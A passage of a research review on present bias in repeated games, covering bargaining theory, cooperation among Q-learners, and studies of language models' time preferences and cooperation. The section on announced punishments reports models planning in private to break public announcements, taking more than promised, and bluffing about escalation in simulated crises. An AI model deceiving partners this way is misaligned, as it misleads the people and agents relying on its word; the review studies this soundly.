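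These results depend on how the players predict each other. If they instead respond to each other's actual strategies, even ones they cannot make sense of, Akin finds that naive players agree at once and get the same shares as sophisticated ones. He considers naive backward induction more suitable when players have no experience with each other and can only put themselves in the other's position. By that reasoning, naivety should matter most early in a relationship.

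### When naivety helps

Present bias can make partners work harder on a joint project. In Weinschenk (2021), *On the benefits of time-inconsistent preferences*, partners can benefit from being time-inconsistent, and do better if they are naive. As Haan and Hauck describe the model, players' chance of winning a shared prize rises with their total effort. The bias makes them want to win quickly, which counteracts the temptation to let others do the work.

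A small example shows why. Two partners try to win a prize worth 1 to each of them. In every round, each chooses an effort e, which adds e to the chance of winning in that round and reduces that partner's payoff by 2e². If they fail, they try again. With δ = 0.9, the efforts are as follows.

| Players | Effort per round | Long-run value to each |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.104 | 0.649 |
| β = 0.5, sophisticated | 0.172 | 0.695 |
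| β = 0.5, naive about both | 0.177 | 0.696 |
| Best joint effort | 0.187 | 0.696 |

The effort and the prize both fall in the current round, so β reduces only the value of trying again later. This makes winning now more important, and players raise their effort towards the joint optimum. Naive players also expect to be unbiased in later rounds, and believe that both of them will then slacken. A second attempt therefore looks less promising, so they try a little harder still. The benefit depends on the prize arriving promptly. If it came some rounds after the effort, β would reduce the value of the prize but not the burden of the effort.

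Fahn and Hakenes (2014) start from that less favourable timing and show how a team can help people who work too little because the rewards come later. Members who can monitor each other promise to work harder, and the team breaks up if anyone breaks the promise. Each member would then work alone and produce too little, and that prospect keeps them working now. This can succeed even if teamwork has no technical advantage and members are tempted to free-ride. The threat of a breakup would probably not motivate a naive member, who expects to work hard alone from tomorrow and so sees little to lose.

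In *Procrastination in Teams* (Gans and Landry, 2016), the effect of naivety depends on what a person concludes when they discover their own bias. Two people have two rounds to complete three tasks. Each can do one task per round at a cost c, and each gets 1 if all three tasks are completed. At least one of them has to work in the first round, and each would prefer it to be the other.

Suppose c is 0.2 and β is 0.5. If at least one task is done by the end of the first round, the second round is worth 0.8 to each player on average. A biased player gains 0.2 by working in the first round. If it instead relies on a partner who works with probability p, it gains 0.4p, so it works only if p is below one half. Two unbiased players would each work with probability 0.75.

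A naive player expects both players to be unbiased, then finds that it is biased itself. Bayes' rule does not determine what it should now believe, because it had thought this impossible. If it changes no other belief, it still expects its partner to work with probability 0.75, so it leaves the work to the partner. If it concludes that its partner is also biased but still thinks the player is unbiased, it expects the partner to leave the work to it, so it has to work.

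| Pair | Chance that each works in round 1 | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Two unbiased players | 0.75 | 6% |
| Two biased players who know all this about each other | 0.50 | 25% |
| Two naive players who revise nothing else | 0 | 100% |
| Two naive players, of whom one revises its view of the partner | 0 and 1 | 0% |

The last pair always finishes the project without wasted effort. Gans and Landry prove more generally that two naive players achieve this exactly when one revises its beliefs about the partner's bias more deeply than those about its own, and the other does not. They criticise earlier models, including a version of Haan and Hauck's, because these in effect make everyone's bias public as soon as the present arrives, which removes such differences. Their own result relies on two players reacting differently to the same surprise, which the model does not explain. Two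 naive players who react alike can do far worse than two unbiased ones.

### Do players learn about their own bias?

Akin allows naive bargainers to learn from rejected offers. In the simplest version, one rejection makes a naive player fully aware of its bias. This gives its unbiased opponent a reason to make an offer that it knows the player will refuse. With a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.95, the opponent can settle now for 0.76 of the pie. If it provokes a rejection instead, the newly sophisticated player will offer it 0.91 in the next round, which is worth 0.86 today. With a δ of 0.9, the opponent would lose slightly more from the delay than it would gain from the player's learning, so the two agree at once.

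In Akin's more gradual version, each rejection is one more piece of evidence. A player who initially sees a 1 in 10 chance that it will be impatient later might raise this to 3 in 12 after two rejections and 11 in 20 after ten. The opponent holds out until what the player would learn from another rejection no longer justifies the delay, so there is a date before which they never agree. Akin's published version, *Time inconsistency and learning in bargaining games* (2007), extends this to sophisticated opponents. Agreement always comes late if the players are patient enough, and comes at once if the naive player's beliefs are firm enough. In one of Akin's examples, with a δ of 0.995, immediate agreement requires an initial belief as firm as one based on about 3,000 observations.

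These results are all theoretical, and in the model the opponent understands how the naive player learns, but the player does not. Akin cites a study of health clubs by DellaVigna and Malmendier as evidence that people learn. Members with monthly or annual contracts would on average have saved money by paying per visit, and four fifths of the contracts ended in cancellation, which they attribute largely to learning. Haan and Hauck take the opposite view, that naive people never learn, and consider it consistent with casual observation. Both views could be right in different situations, since Akin expects people to learn within a particular setting without applying the lesson elsewhere.

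How much a player in a repeated game can learn about its own bias depends on how often its plans are tested. A player who keeps planning to start cooperating tomorrow sees that plan fail every round. A player whose threat of punishment deters its partner never has to carry out the threat, so it gets no evidence about whether it would. It could therefore remain naive about punishment for as long as cooperation lasts, and discover its bias only when somebody defects.

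A partner may also conclude from a defection that the defector is short-sighted. Aramendia and Wen (2020), in *Myopic perception in repeated games*, point out that the folk theorem requires players to keep regarding a player as patient after that player deviates. They find that if the others instead stop treating a deviator as a long-run player, and the one-round game has a single Nash equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other outcome, then the repeated game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

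The prisoner's dilemma does not meet that condition, because mutual cooperation gives both players a higher payoff than mutual defection. Grim trigger should still work there, since the offender only has to defect permanently, which a short-sighted player would be willing to do. A penance would not work, because a partner who now believes that the offender cares only about the current round will not expect it to give up a point for the sake of later rounds.

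## Do non-exponentially discounting learners cooperate when they train together?

The theory so far describes players who know the game and can work out each other's strategies. Reinforcement learners have to discover by trial and error that cooperation pays, while their partners are changing too. Researchers have run many such experiments with exponential learners, which generally cooperate more when γ is higher. No published experiment appears to have put β–δ or hyperbolic learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the exponential results suggest what they would do. (Figures without a named source in this section are original calculations.)

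### Strategies that learners can settle on

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses pairs of Q-learners that remember only the previous round. They play the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b. If b is 5 and c is 1, each player gets 4 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 5.

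A strategy is stable if two learners using it return to it after small disturbances to their estimated values. The table gives the conditions for learners that rarely explore (choose an action at random).

| Strategy | When it cooperates | Stable if | With b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Never | Always | Always |
| Grim trigger | After mutual cooperation only | γ > c/b | γ > 0.20 |
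| Win-stay, lose-shift | After both players did the same thing | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 0.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | After the partner cooperated | Never | Never |
| Always cooperate | Always | Never | Never |

Tit-for-tat fails because a partner using it responds only to the learner's latest move. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile either after every history or after none, so the learner drifts towards always cooperating or always defecting.

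The future-weight test also applies to grim trigger. A defector gains 1 and loses 4 in every later round, so W must be at least 0.25, which an exponential learner reaches at a γ of 0.2. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a defection leads to one round of mutual defection before both players cooperate again. The defector still gains 1 but loses 4 only in the next round, so the condition depends on that round's weight.

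An exponential learner's γ determines both W and the next round's weight, but a β–δ learner can have a large W and still give the next round little weight. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, W is 3.8 and the next round's weight is 0.19. Grim trigger would be stable for two such learners, but win-stay, lose-shift would not.

Geng and colleagues find similar conditions in other settings. When players meet strangers and see their reputations with probability q, cooperating with those in good standing is stable if γq exceeds c/b. When a group's contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in good times and 1.2 in bad times, cooperation can last in groups of three once γ reaches 0.625, but groups of four need γ above 0.75. In both settings, the loss from a single defection comes in the next round, so a β–δ learner would need βδ above the same limit.

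In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, win-stay, lose-shift cannot be an equilibrium. In the running game, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round, so the loss is too small to deter defection for any γ below 1. With payoffs of 4, 0, 6 and 1, the loss rises to 3, and γ needs to be at least two thirds. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) uses these payoffs to compare a γ of 0.9 with one of 0.2, letting the two agents learn in turn, and concludes that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium if γ is large enough.

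### Exploration breaks grim trigger

A learner has to explore, and its partner can't tell a random defection from a deliberate one. Suppose each learner acts at random in 1 per cent of rounds, and so does the opposite of what its strategy prescribes in 0.5 per cent. Two grim-trigger learners then stop cooperating after about 100 rounds on average. They start again only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes about 40,000 rounds, so they cooperate in roughly 0.25 per cent of rounds overall. Two win-stay, lose-shift learners cooperate in about 98 per cent, because each accident interrupts their cooperation for only two rounds.

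Exploration also sets an upper limit on γ for grim trigger. After cooperation breaks down, a very patient learner does better to keep cooperating alone, losing 1 a round, because its partner may cooperate by accident and restore mutual cooperation. With b = 5, c = 1 and 1 per cent exploration, the formula in Geng and colleagues gives a limit of about 0.985. The future-weight test has no upper limit for grim trigger because it ignores accidents.

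Geng and colleagues also simulate the game, starting both learners from always defecting and gradually reducing exploration to 1 per cent. Across 100 runs, the learners moved to win-stay, lose-shift, as predicted. Every run used a γ of 0.999, which is above the limit for grim trigger, so the simulations do not show how cooperation changes with γ.

### Why learners may keep defecting

Always defecting is stable at every γ, so learners can get stuck defecting even when a cooperative strategy is also stable. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* shows how often this happens in simulations of 150,000 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with discount factors from 0.525 to 0.975 and 100 games of a million rounds per combination. Grim trigger is an equilibrium for every combination, yet defection dominates over part of the range.

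The payoff to a lone cooperator helps explain the difference. It doesn't appear in the test for grim trigger, because two players who both follow that strategy never receive it. But a learner that tries cooperating while its partner still defects gets this payoff every time, and the worse it is, the less cooperation the simulations produce. The paper counts a strategy as cooperative only if it resumes cooperation after mutual defection, which excludes grim trigger. The most common cooperative outcomes are win-stay lose-shift, always cooperating, and switching back and forth together between cooperation and defection.

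In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that learners can also escape from defection if their initial estimates are high enough. Both players in their model share one table of values. They begin by defecting, and payoffs below their estimates lower the estimated value of defecting after mutual defection until cooperating looks better. Both then cooperate, but go back to defecting in the next round. This alternation also lowers the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation, and the learners end up with win-stay, lose-shift. Bertrand and colleagues illustrate this with a γ of 0.6. Sharing a table makes escape easier because both players switch to cooperating at the same moment, whereas separate learners may switch at different times, so that one cooperates while the other still defects.

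Learners that never stop exploring keep moving between strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, measure the share of time that learners spend in each pair of strategies. They argue that a strategy lasts longer when there is a larger gap between the estimated values of its preferred action and the alternative, because random errors are then less likely to reverse their order. A rule based on this idea scores between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect, at predicting whether cooperative strategies dominate in their simulations.

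A simplified version of their comparison suggests that present bias would be a serious obstacle to cooperation. In the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and almost no exploration, defecting is worth 1 point more than cooperating when both learners always defect. Under win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 4γ − 1 points more than defecting. This advantage is larger than the one for defecting only if γ is above 0.5, twice the value at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable. For β–δ learners, βδ must be above 0.5, which is impossible if β is 0.5 or less.

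### What happens when γ changes

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes how γ and the learning rate affect cooperation between two Q-learners. The learners play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for a lone defector and −0.2 for a lone cooperator. Cooperation is high when γ is high and the learning rate is low, so that each new result changes the estimates only slightly. When both are low, the players still cooperate to a limited extent. At other settings, both players defect. Zheng and colleagues report that the cooperating players use win-stay, lose-shift.

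They also describe a study of deep Q-learners, which use neural networks instead of tables. As γ rose, clusters of cooperators spread until everyone cooperated. Changing the temptation to defect had little effect.

Two studies in which players also have reputations fit this pattern. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), raising γ at a learning rate of 0.1 increased cooperation markedly, while raising the learning rate at a γ of 0.9 reduced it. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) varies both from 0.1 to 0.9 and finds that slow learning and a high γ generally favour cooperation. A fast learner overwrites what it learned from earlier rounds, so a few bad results can end its cooperation even if it gives the future a lot of weight.

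The effect of γ can depend on other parameters. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) studies players who contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally. Cooperation rises steadily with γ when r is 2.05 or 2.66, but the paper reports a different pattern for a range of r that includes neither value. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) considers a game whose payoffs depend on the state of the environment. How many outcomes the learners can settle on, and whether they cooperate more than half the time in those outcomes, depends on the combination of γ and the amount of exploration.

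None of these experiments can show whether W or the weight on the next round matters more, because raising an exponential learner's γ increases both.

### Cooperation without concern for the future

Learners can also cooperate for reasons unrelated to patience. Geng and colleagues show this for a game in which the learners have no memory of past moves, so they can't reward or punish them in later rounds. Each learner updates the value of the action it prefers much more often than the value of the other one. When both defect, the estimated value of defecting falls quickly, while the estimate for cooperating stays high because they rarely test it, so they soon switch back to cooperating. If the starting estimates are high enough, the learners cooperate most of the time as long as exploration stays below 1 − √(c/b), a limit that doesn't depend on γ and is about 29 per cent when b is 2 and c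 is 1.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) finds the same kind of behaviour in simulations. Its Q-learners have no memory of past play, so they can't retaliate, yet they go through irregular cycles of cooperation and defection when joint cooperation pays well enough. Similar errors may explain the limited cooperation among the short-sighted learners in the map by Zheng and colleagues. A researcher who finds that strongly present-biased learners cooperate would have to rule out this explanation before attributing the cooperation to the shape of their discount curve.

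### Hyperbolic learners in teams

Farrukh Ali's doctoral work at Kansas State University comes closest to a multi-agent test of hyperbolic discounting. In his research plan, each agent in a cooperative team draws a hazard rate at the start of an episode and uses the matching exponential discount factor. This makes some agents short-sighted and others far-sighted, and Ali hypothesizes that the team will therefore cope better with an unknown hazard. His dissertation abstract reports that applying hyperbolic discounting to multi-agent systems revealed "the potential for improved cooperation among agents", but it gives no figures and does not name the tasks.

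Neither document describes a task in which the agents' interests conflict. In a team, "cooperation" means coordinating on a common goal, and an agent that shares that goal has nothing to gain by defecting. Better teamwork would therefore not show that hyperbolic agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

Ali's plan also spreads different horizons across the team, whereas the multi-horizon agent of Fedus and colleagues combines them internally. In the running prisoner's dilemma, if each of two agents drew its hazard from an exponential distribution with mean 1, each would have a W of at least 1 in half of the episodes, but both would in only a quarter of them. If each agent instead averaged the same discount curves, both would discount hyperbolically with a k of 1, and in theory grim trigger could sustain their cooperation in every episode.

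*Hyperbolic Discounting in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have already proposed hyperbolic discounting for multi-agent learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) studies a single agent with β–δ discounting, whose later self may abandon the policy that was best at the start and so lower its overall return. Researchers could test such agents in the repeated dilemmas that exponential learners already play.

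### An experiment with matched future weights

An experimenter could test whether the shape of the discount curve matters by training learners with the same W but different curves. The game in Zheng and colleagues' map is a good choice because exponential learners' behaviour in it is already known. Multiplying its payoffs by 5 gives a donation game with b = 6 and c = 1. Grim trigger then requires a W of at least 0.2, and win-stay, lose-shift requires a weight of at least 0.2 on the next round.

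| Learner | Weight on next round | W | Grim trigger possible? | Win-stay, lose-shift possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 6/7 | 0.86 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential, γ = 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Many horizons, k = 1, γ up to 0.797 | 0.40 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| β–δ, β = 1/6, δ = 6/7 | 0.14 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Exponential, γ = 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.17 | No | No |

Three of these learners have a W of 1, but they should not all cooperate equally often. If they remember one round and keep exploring 1 per cent of the time, the exponential and many-horizon learners can use win-stay, lose-shift and cooperate in about 98 per cent of rounds. The β–δ learners should cooperate far less, because they would have to rely on grim trigger, and accidental defections keep ending cooperation under that strategy.

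This gap should narrow if exploration fades to zero, because accidents then stop and grim trigger can last. It should also narrow if the learners remember two rounds, because they can then answer a defection with two rounds of mutual defection. The β–δ learner gives those two rounds a combined weight of 0.27, which is enough to deter it from defecting.

The other two learners are controls. The exponential learner with a γ of 6/7 has the same long-run patience as the β–δ learner, so comparing the two shows the effect of β. The one with a γ of 1/7 gives the next round the same weight as the β–δ learner does but is too impatient for either strategy, so any cooperation between two such learners must have another cause, such as outdated value estimates. Starting values can decide whether learners escape from defection. The three learners with a W of 1 all value steady mutual cooperation at 10,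 so the experimenter can make them equally optimistic at the start.

Experiments should include both sophisticated and naive β–δ learners. Training each learner against a fixed program first would also help. The program doesn't change as the learner learns, so if the learner fails to cooperate with grim trigger, the cause lies in the learner's own values or training.

Geng and colleagues leave punishment to future work, but their method could test whether learners carry out punishments that make them lose points themselves. In the earlier example, a player with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.75 planned a punishment that would make it lose 4 points, then refused to carry it out. An exponential learner with a γ of 0.6 has the same W of 1.5, so it would also refuse, but it would already prefer not to punish when planning one round ahead.

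The experimenter can check this by reading the learners' stored values, or by offering them, one round in advance, a free action that commits them to punishing. A sophisticated β–δ learner should take it, and an exponential learner should decline. A naive β–δ learner would have no reason to take it, since it already predicts that it will punish.

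## Do language models show present bias, and does it affect their repeated play?

A reinforcement learner discounts by numbers that its designer chose, such as γ, or β and δ. A language model has no comparable number. It learns mostly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and an accurate prediction counts the same whether the text recommends patience or haste. Developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, which may involve a γ, but that γ covers delays between steps of the model's own output. It doesn't settle whether the model would take $100 today or $120 in a year. Researchers therefore infer a model's time preference from its choices, as they do with people. (Figures without a named source in this section are original calculations.)

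### What money questions reveal

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treats as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, money received after that delay has a weight of one half. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbola also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The main analysis excluded models with inconsistent answers, so this trend describes only the remaining models.

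Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models put considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape of the models' discount curves doesn't support this on its own, because a hyperbola with a large k falls steeply. The shape doesn't show preference reversals either. Every question offered an immediate option, and an agent that updates its beliefs about survival, as in Sozou's model, would give hyperbolic answers to such questions without reversing its preferences.

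*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reliability score, which is 1 when a single rate explains every choice, was at least 0.80 for all but one model and tended to be higher for newer models.

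These rates are far too low to interfere with cooperation. If a model with the 11.4 per cent rate played one round a day and valued points as it values money, its future weight W would be above 3,000, while grim trigger in the running prisoner's dilemma requires only 1. A separate cut for everything beyond the present could still matter, but the answers suggest that any such cut is small. With a β of 0.9, a model would want at least $111 in a month to give up $100 now. The largest one-month offer was $105, so the model would always take the $100, and no rate up to 20 per cent, the highest that *EconEvals* considered, would explain those choices. GPT-5's reliability score of 0.98 is hard to reconcile with such a bias.

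Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, estimated β and δ directly. They asked seven models how much money in one year, and how much in ten years, would be as good as $100 today, and compared the answers with those from a survey of people in 53 countries. The table shows the estimates their formulas give for the median answers.

| | Sum in one year | Sum in ten years | δ per year | β |
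|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 countries and 7 models | $200 | $1,000 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| The 7 models alone | $105 | $259 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok conclude that β and δ are both higher in the models than in almost every country. They also report a δ above 1 for four models, but their own summary figures contradict this. The models' answers range from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten, so δ can't exceed 0.97. The same answers imply a β above 1 for at least one model, which would be a bias towards the future.

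A simpler explanation is that the models were calculating interest. After ten years at 10 per cent, $100 becomes $259, and after one year at 5 per cent it becomes $105. A model that uses one familiar rate for a short loan and another for a long investment will seem to have a β above 1 even if it has no preference between dates. Because points in a game earn no interest, money questions are a poor way to find out how a model would weigh them.

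Small models look less patient than those in *EconEvals*, though still more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 27-item questionnaire of choices between money now and money later. It reports a k below 0.005 per day for the models, three to eight times lower than the value of about 0.013 for people. At those values, a payment due in 100 days has a weight of 0.43 for people and 0.70 to 0.86 for the models, while the rates in *EconEvals* would give 0.97 to 0.99. Reasoning step by step made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

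### How much depends on the question

GPT-4o appears in several of these studies, and the results are hard to recognise as belonging to the same model.

| Study | Task | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choose $1,000 now or another sum in 1 to 60 months | A close fit to a hyperbola |
| *EconEvals* | Choose for a user and explain the choice | 6.7 per cent a year, reliability 0.87 |
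| Mazyaki and colleagues | Name the row of a list at which to switch to the later payment, with no explanation | Scattered answers |

The last row comes from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 models. Some gave the same answer in every trial, while others varied so much that Mazyaki and colleagues compare them to random number generators. Telling a model to be future-oriented or present-oriented had the intended effect in only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented.

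*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise finds that most models, including several that reason before they answer, don't respond to the delay and the size of the reward for waiting as discounting predicts. The high reliability scores in *EconEvals* may therefore be partly due to its request for an explanation, or to its choice of large commercial models.

Minor details matter less for those models. *EconEvals* tested six models with 36 different names for the user. The choice of model accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in interest rates, and the name had no significant effect. Language may matter much more. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measures how much money models accept for a user's inconvenience, and switching the prompt from English to another language nearly always raised the sum, sometimes as much as a hundredfold. That study doesn't measure discounting, but the results of a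 money-or-delay test in one language could also fail to hold in others.

A model may also be imitating people. Its training text is likely to include discounting questionnaires, typical human answers and textbook accounts of hyperbolic discounting, and any of these could lead it to give hyperbolic answers. The models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested were several times more patient than people, so copying the average respondent can't fully explain their discounting. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, the measured preferences of the two responsive models depended partly on the role or situation in the prompt. These models favoured sooner payments when told to imagine a national disaster and later ones when told to act as a finance minister. None of the 12 models in the study responded to being placed in Iran, the United States or Europe.

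Testing for present bias itself would take one more step. After asking a model about two future dates, a researcher could tell it that the earlier date has arrived and ask again. Halevy found that human experiments lacked this repeated question, which is much easier to put to a model because no time has to pass before asking again.

### Do stated preferences predict what a model does?

A model can give patient answers and still choose badly when it has to meet a goal by a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline by which the money was needed. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Only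 leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. The smaller Claude models did so by using a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

This evidence still comes from a questionnaire. *EconEvals* looks for evidence that its scores predict behaviour elsewhere, but only for a different test, about efficiency and equality. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour by making models wait for a reward, minute by minute, alongside other agents. So far, a low interest rate on a questionnaire is weak evidence that a model will persist with a long task or keep cooperating with a partner.

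### Repeated games with a stated horizon

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the prompt, they gave each model the payoffs, the history of the match and the probability that it would end after each round, and instructed it to maximize its total score. The models played against each other and ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

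| Chance of ending after each round | W from that chance alone | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 3 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's rates move in the direction the future-weight test predicts. Its high rate at a 25 per cent chance of ending is also evidence against a severe present bias, because a β below one third would have put its W below 1. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when the game was most likely to end. Patience can't explain that, since even a fully patient player has a W of only 0.33 there.

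However, the rates are averages over many kinds of opponent, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once. Low-scoring strategies also died out between phases of a tournament. GPT-4o mini was gone by the third of five phases in the harshest condition, so its 96 per cent rate comes from relatively few rounds. Both models are also old now.

A high rate of cooperation is weak evidence of patience if the prompt does not state when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used the same payoffs in games of 15 rounds, and models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time until the end. Its first version compared this result with the theory for games with a known last round, which predicts that cooperation unravels. A later version withdraws the comparison because the prompts did not state when the game would end.

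Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the discount factor, γ, itself in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In their donation game, only one agent in each pair can donate and no two agents meet twice, so a donor can gain only through its reputation. In one version, the recipient posts a public message about what the donor did. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium if the game has no last round and γ is at least c/b, the cost of a donation divided by its benefit.

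With a γ of 0.99 and no gossip, six of the eight models never donated. With gossip, all eight did, at rates from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, while some chat models still donated.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the game with gossip at different discount factors (γ). Cooperation generally rose with γ, most clearly among the reasoning models, which used the discount factor in their written reflections to weigh a donation against its later benefits. The prompt described the game as infinite, but the reported scores imply that each run lasted eight rounds.

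### The discount factor in the prompt and the model's own

A γ in a prompt works as an instruction. In another *EconEvals* test, the prompt gave the user's annual interest rate, and 15 models made the choice that matched it 94 to 100 per cent of the time. The results for different values of γ show a similar skill in a strategic setting, but they don't show how a model would weigh later rounds if the prompt didn't specify γ.

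The time preference of o4-mini may explain little of its cooperation. *EconEvals* puts its interest rate at 3.9 per cent, among the lowest. In the gossip study, it never donated without gossip and donated 98 per cent of the time with it. Adding gossip changed the incentives but presumably not the model's patience.

If a model itself discounted future payoffs, it would need a higher continuation probability than theory requires before it cooperated. But a model might also defect because it expects its opponent to, since always defecting can be an equilibrium. The experimenter should rule this out by using programmed opponents, as *Facing the Grim Truth* did with people, and explaining each program in the prompt. The table gives the lowest continuation probability at which a player in the running game should keep cooperating.

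| Player's own discounting | Against grim trigger | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Present-biased, β = 0.5 | 0.67 | Never |

Watching the last two players play against grim trigger isn't enough to tell them apart, but watching them play against tit-for-tat is, because a player with β below two thirds prefers to defect against tit-for-tat however high the continuation probability is.

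Researchers could also change a model's time preference and see whether its play changes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector to Qwen3-4B's activations, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) tests the same technique on advice about whether to take money now or later. Neither study applies the technique to a repeated game.

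*EconEvals* comes closest to measuring time preference and repeated cooperation together. It tests patience and includes a small test of whether models collude when setting prices in a repeated market. But it summarizes patience as an interest rate, without a separate β for present bias, and treats the collusion results as preliminary. Its results therefore can't show whether present-biased models cooperate less.

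### Announced punishments

No published experiment appears to test whether language models carry out a punishment they announced earlier when doing so reduces their own payoff. Some studies let models punish, and others compare what models say they will do with what they do.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studies a public goods game in which players can pay to reduce the earnings of others. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human study used for comparison, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among the models. Receiving punishment in one round also barely changed how likely models were to punish in the next. This may be because the models don't treat punishment as a threat about later rounds, in which case a stronger concern for the future wouldn't help.

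Language models often break promises. In one example from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), GPT-5-nano announced that it would take one fish from a shared lake and then took five, the most allowed. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three leading models wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, over ten rounds of six different games. When an action differed from the announcement, the private plan usually contained the deviation already, in more than 90 per cent of cases where deception was most common. Present bias therefore doesn't explain most of these broken promises, because a naive present-biased player would plan to keep its word and then abandon the plan.

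*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) deals more directly with threats. In its simulated nuclear crises, models signal a level of escalation and then choose how far to escalate. In one match, a model signalled level 350 but acted at 80, then signalled 725 and acted at 1,000. The initial shortfall could reflect present bias, but the later overshoot suggests bluffing or a change of strategy.

The game in Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Corrupted by Reasoning*, would suit a direct test. A member of its sanctioning group can spend one token to take three from another member. An experimenter could ask a model privately, one round ahead, how many tokens it will spend on a free-rider, and then see how many it spends. Offering the model the free commitment suggested for trained learners would also help, because a model that was bluffing should refuse it.

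## Do impatient people cooperate less in repeated dilemmas?

If two people are alike except that one cares less about the future, that person should cooperate less with a partner they meet repeatedly. Some experimenters test this by changing the game, for example by lengthening the delay between payments. Others measure each person's discounting separately and see whether patient people cooperate more. Changing the game usually has the effect that theory predicts, but the correlations with measured patience are weak and inconsistent. (Figures without a named source in this section are original calculations.)

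### How researchers measure a person's discounting

Researchers usually measure impatience by offering people a series of choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Economists often use a price list, in which the later sum rises from row to row and the person shows where they would switch to it. Psychologists often adjust the immediate sum until the person finds the two options equally attractive. They typically repeat this for delays from a month to several decades and fit a curve to the answers. If a hyperbolic discounter finds $500 now as attractive as $1,000 in 100 days, for example, their discount parameter k is 0.01 per day.

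To separate β from δ, the experimenter also needs to offer a choice between payments on two future dates. Suppose a person finds $8 today as good as $10 in one month, and $9 in one month as good as $10 in two. The first comparison gives a βδ of 0.8 and the second gives a monthly δ of 0.9, so β is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

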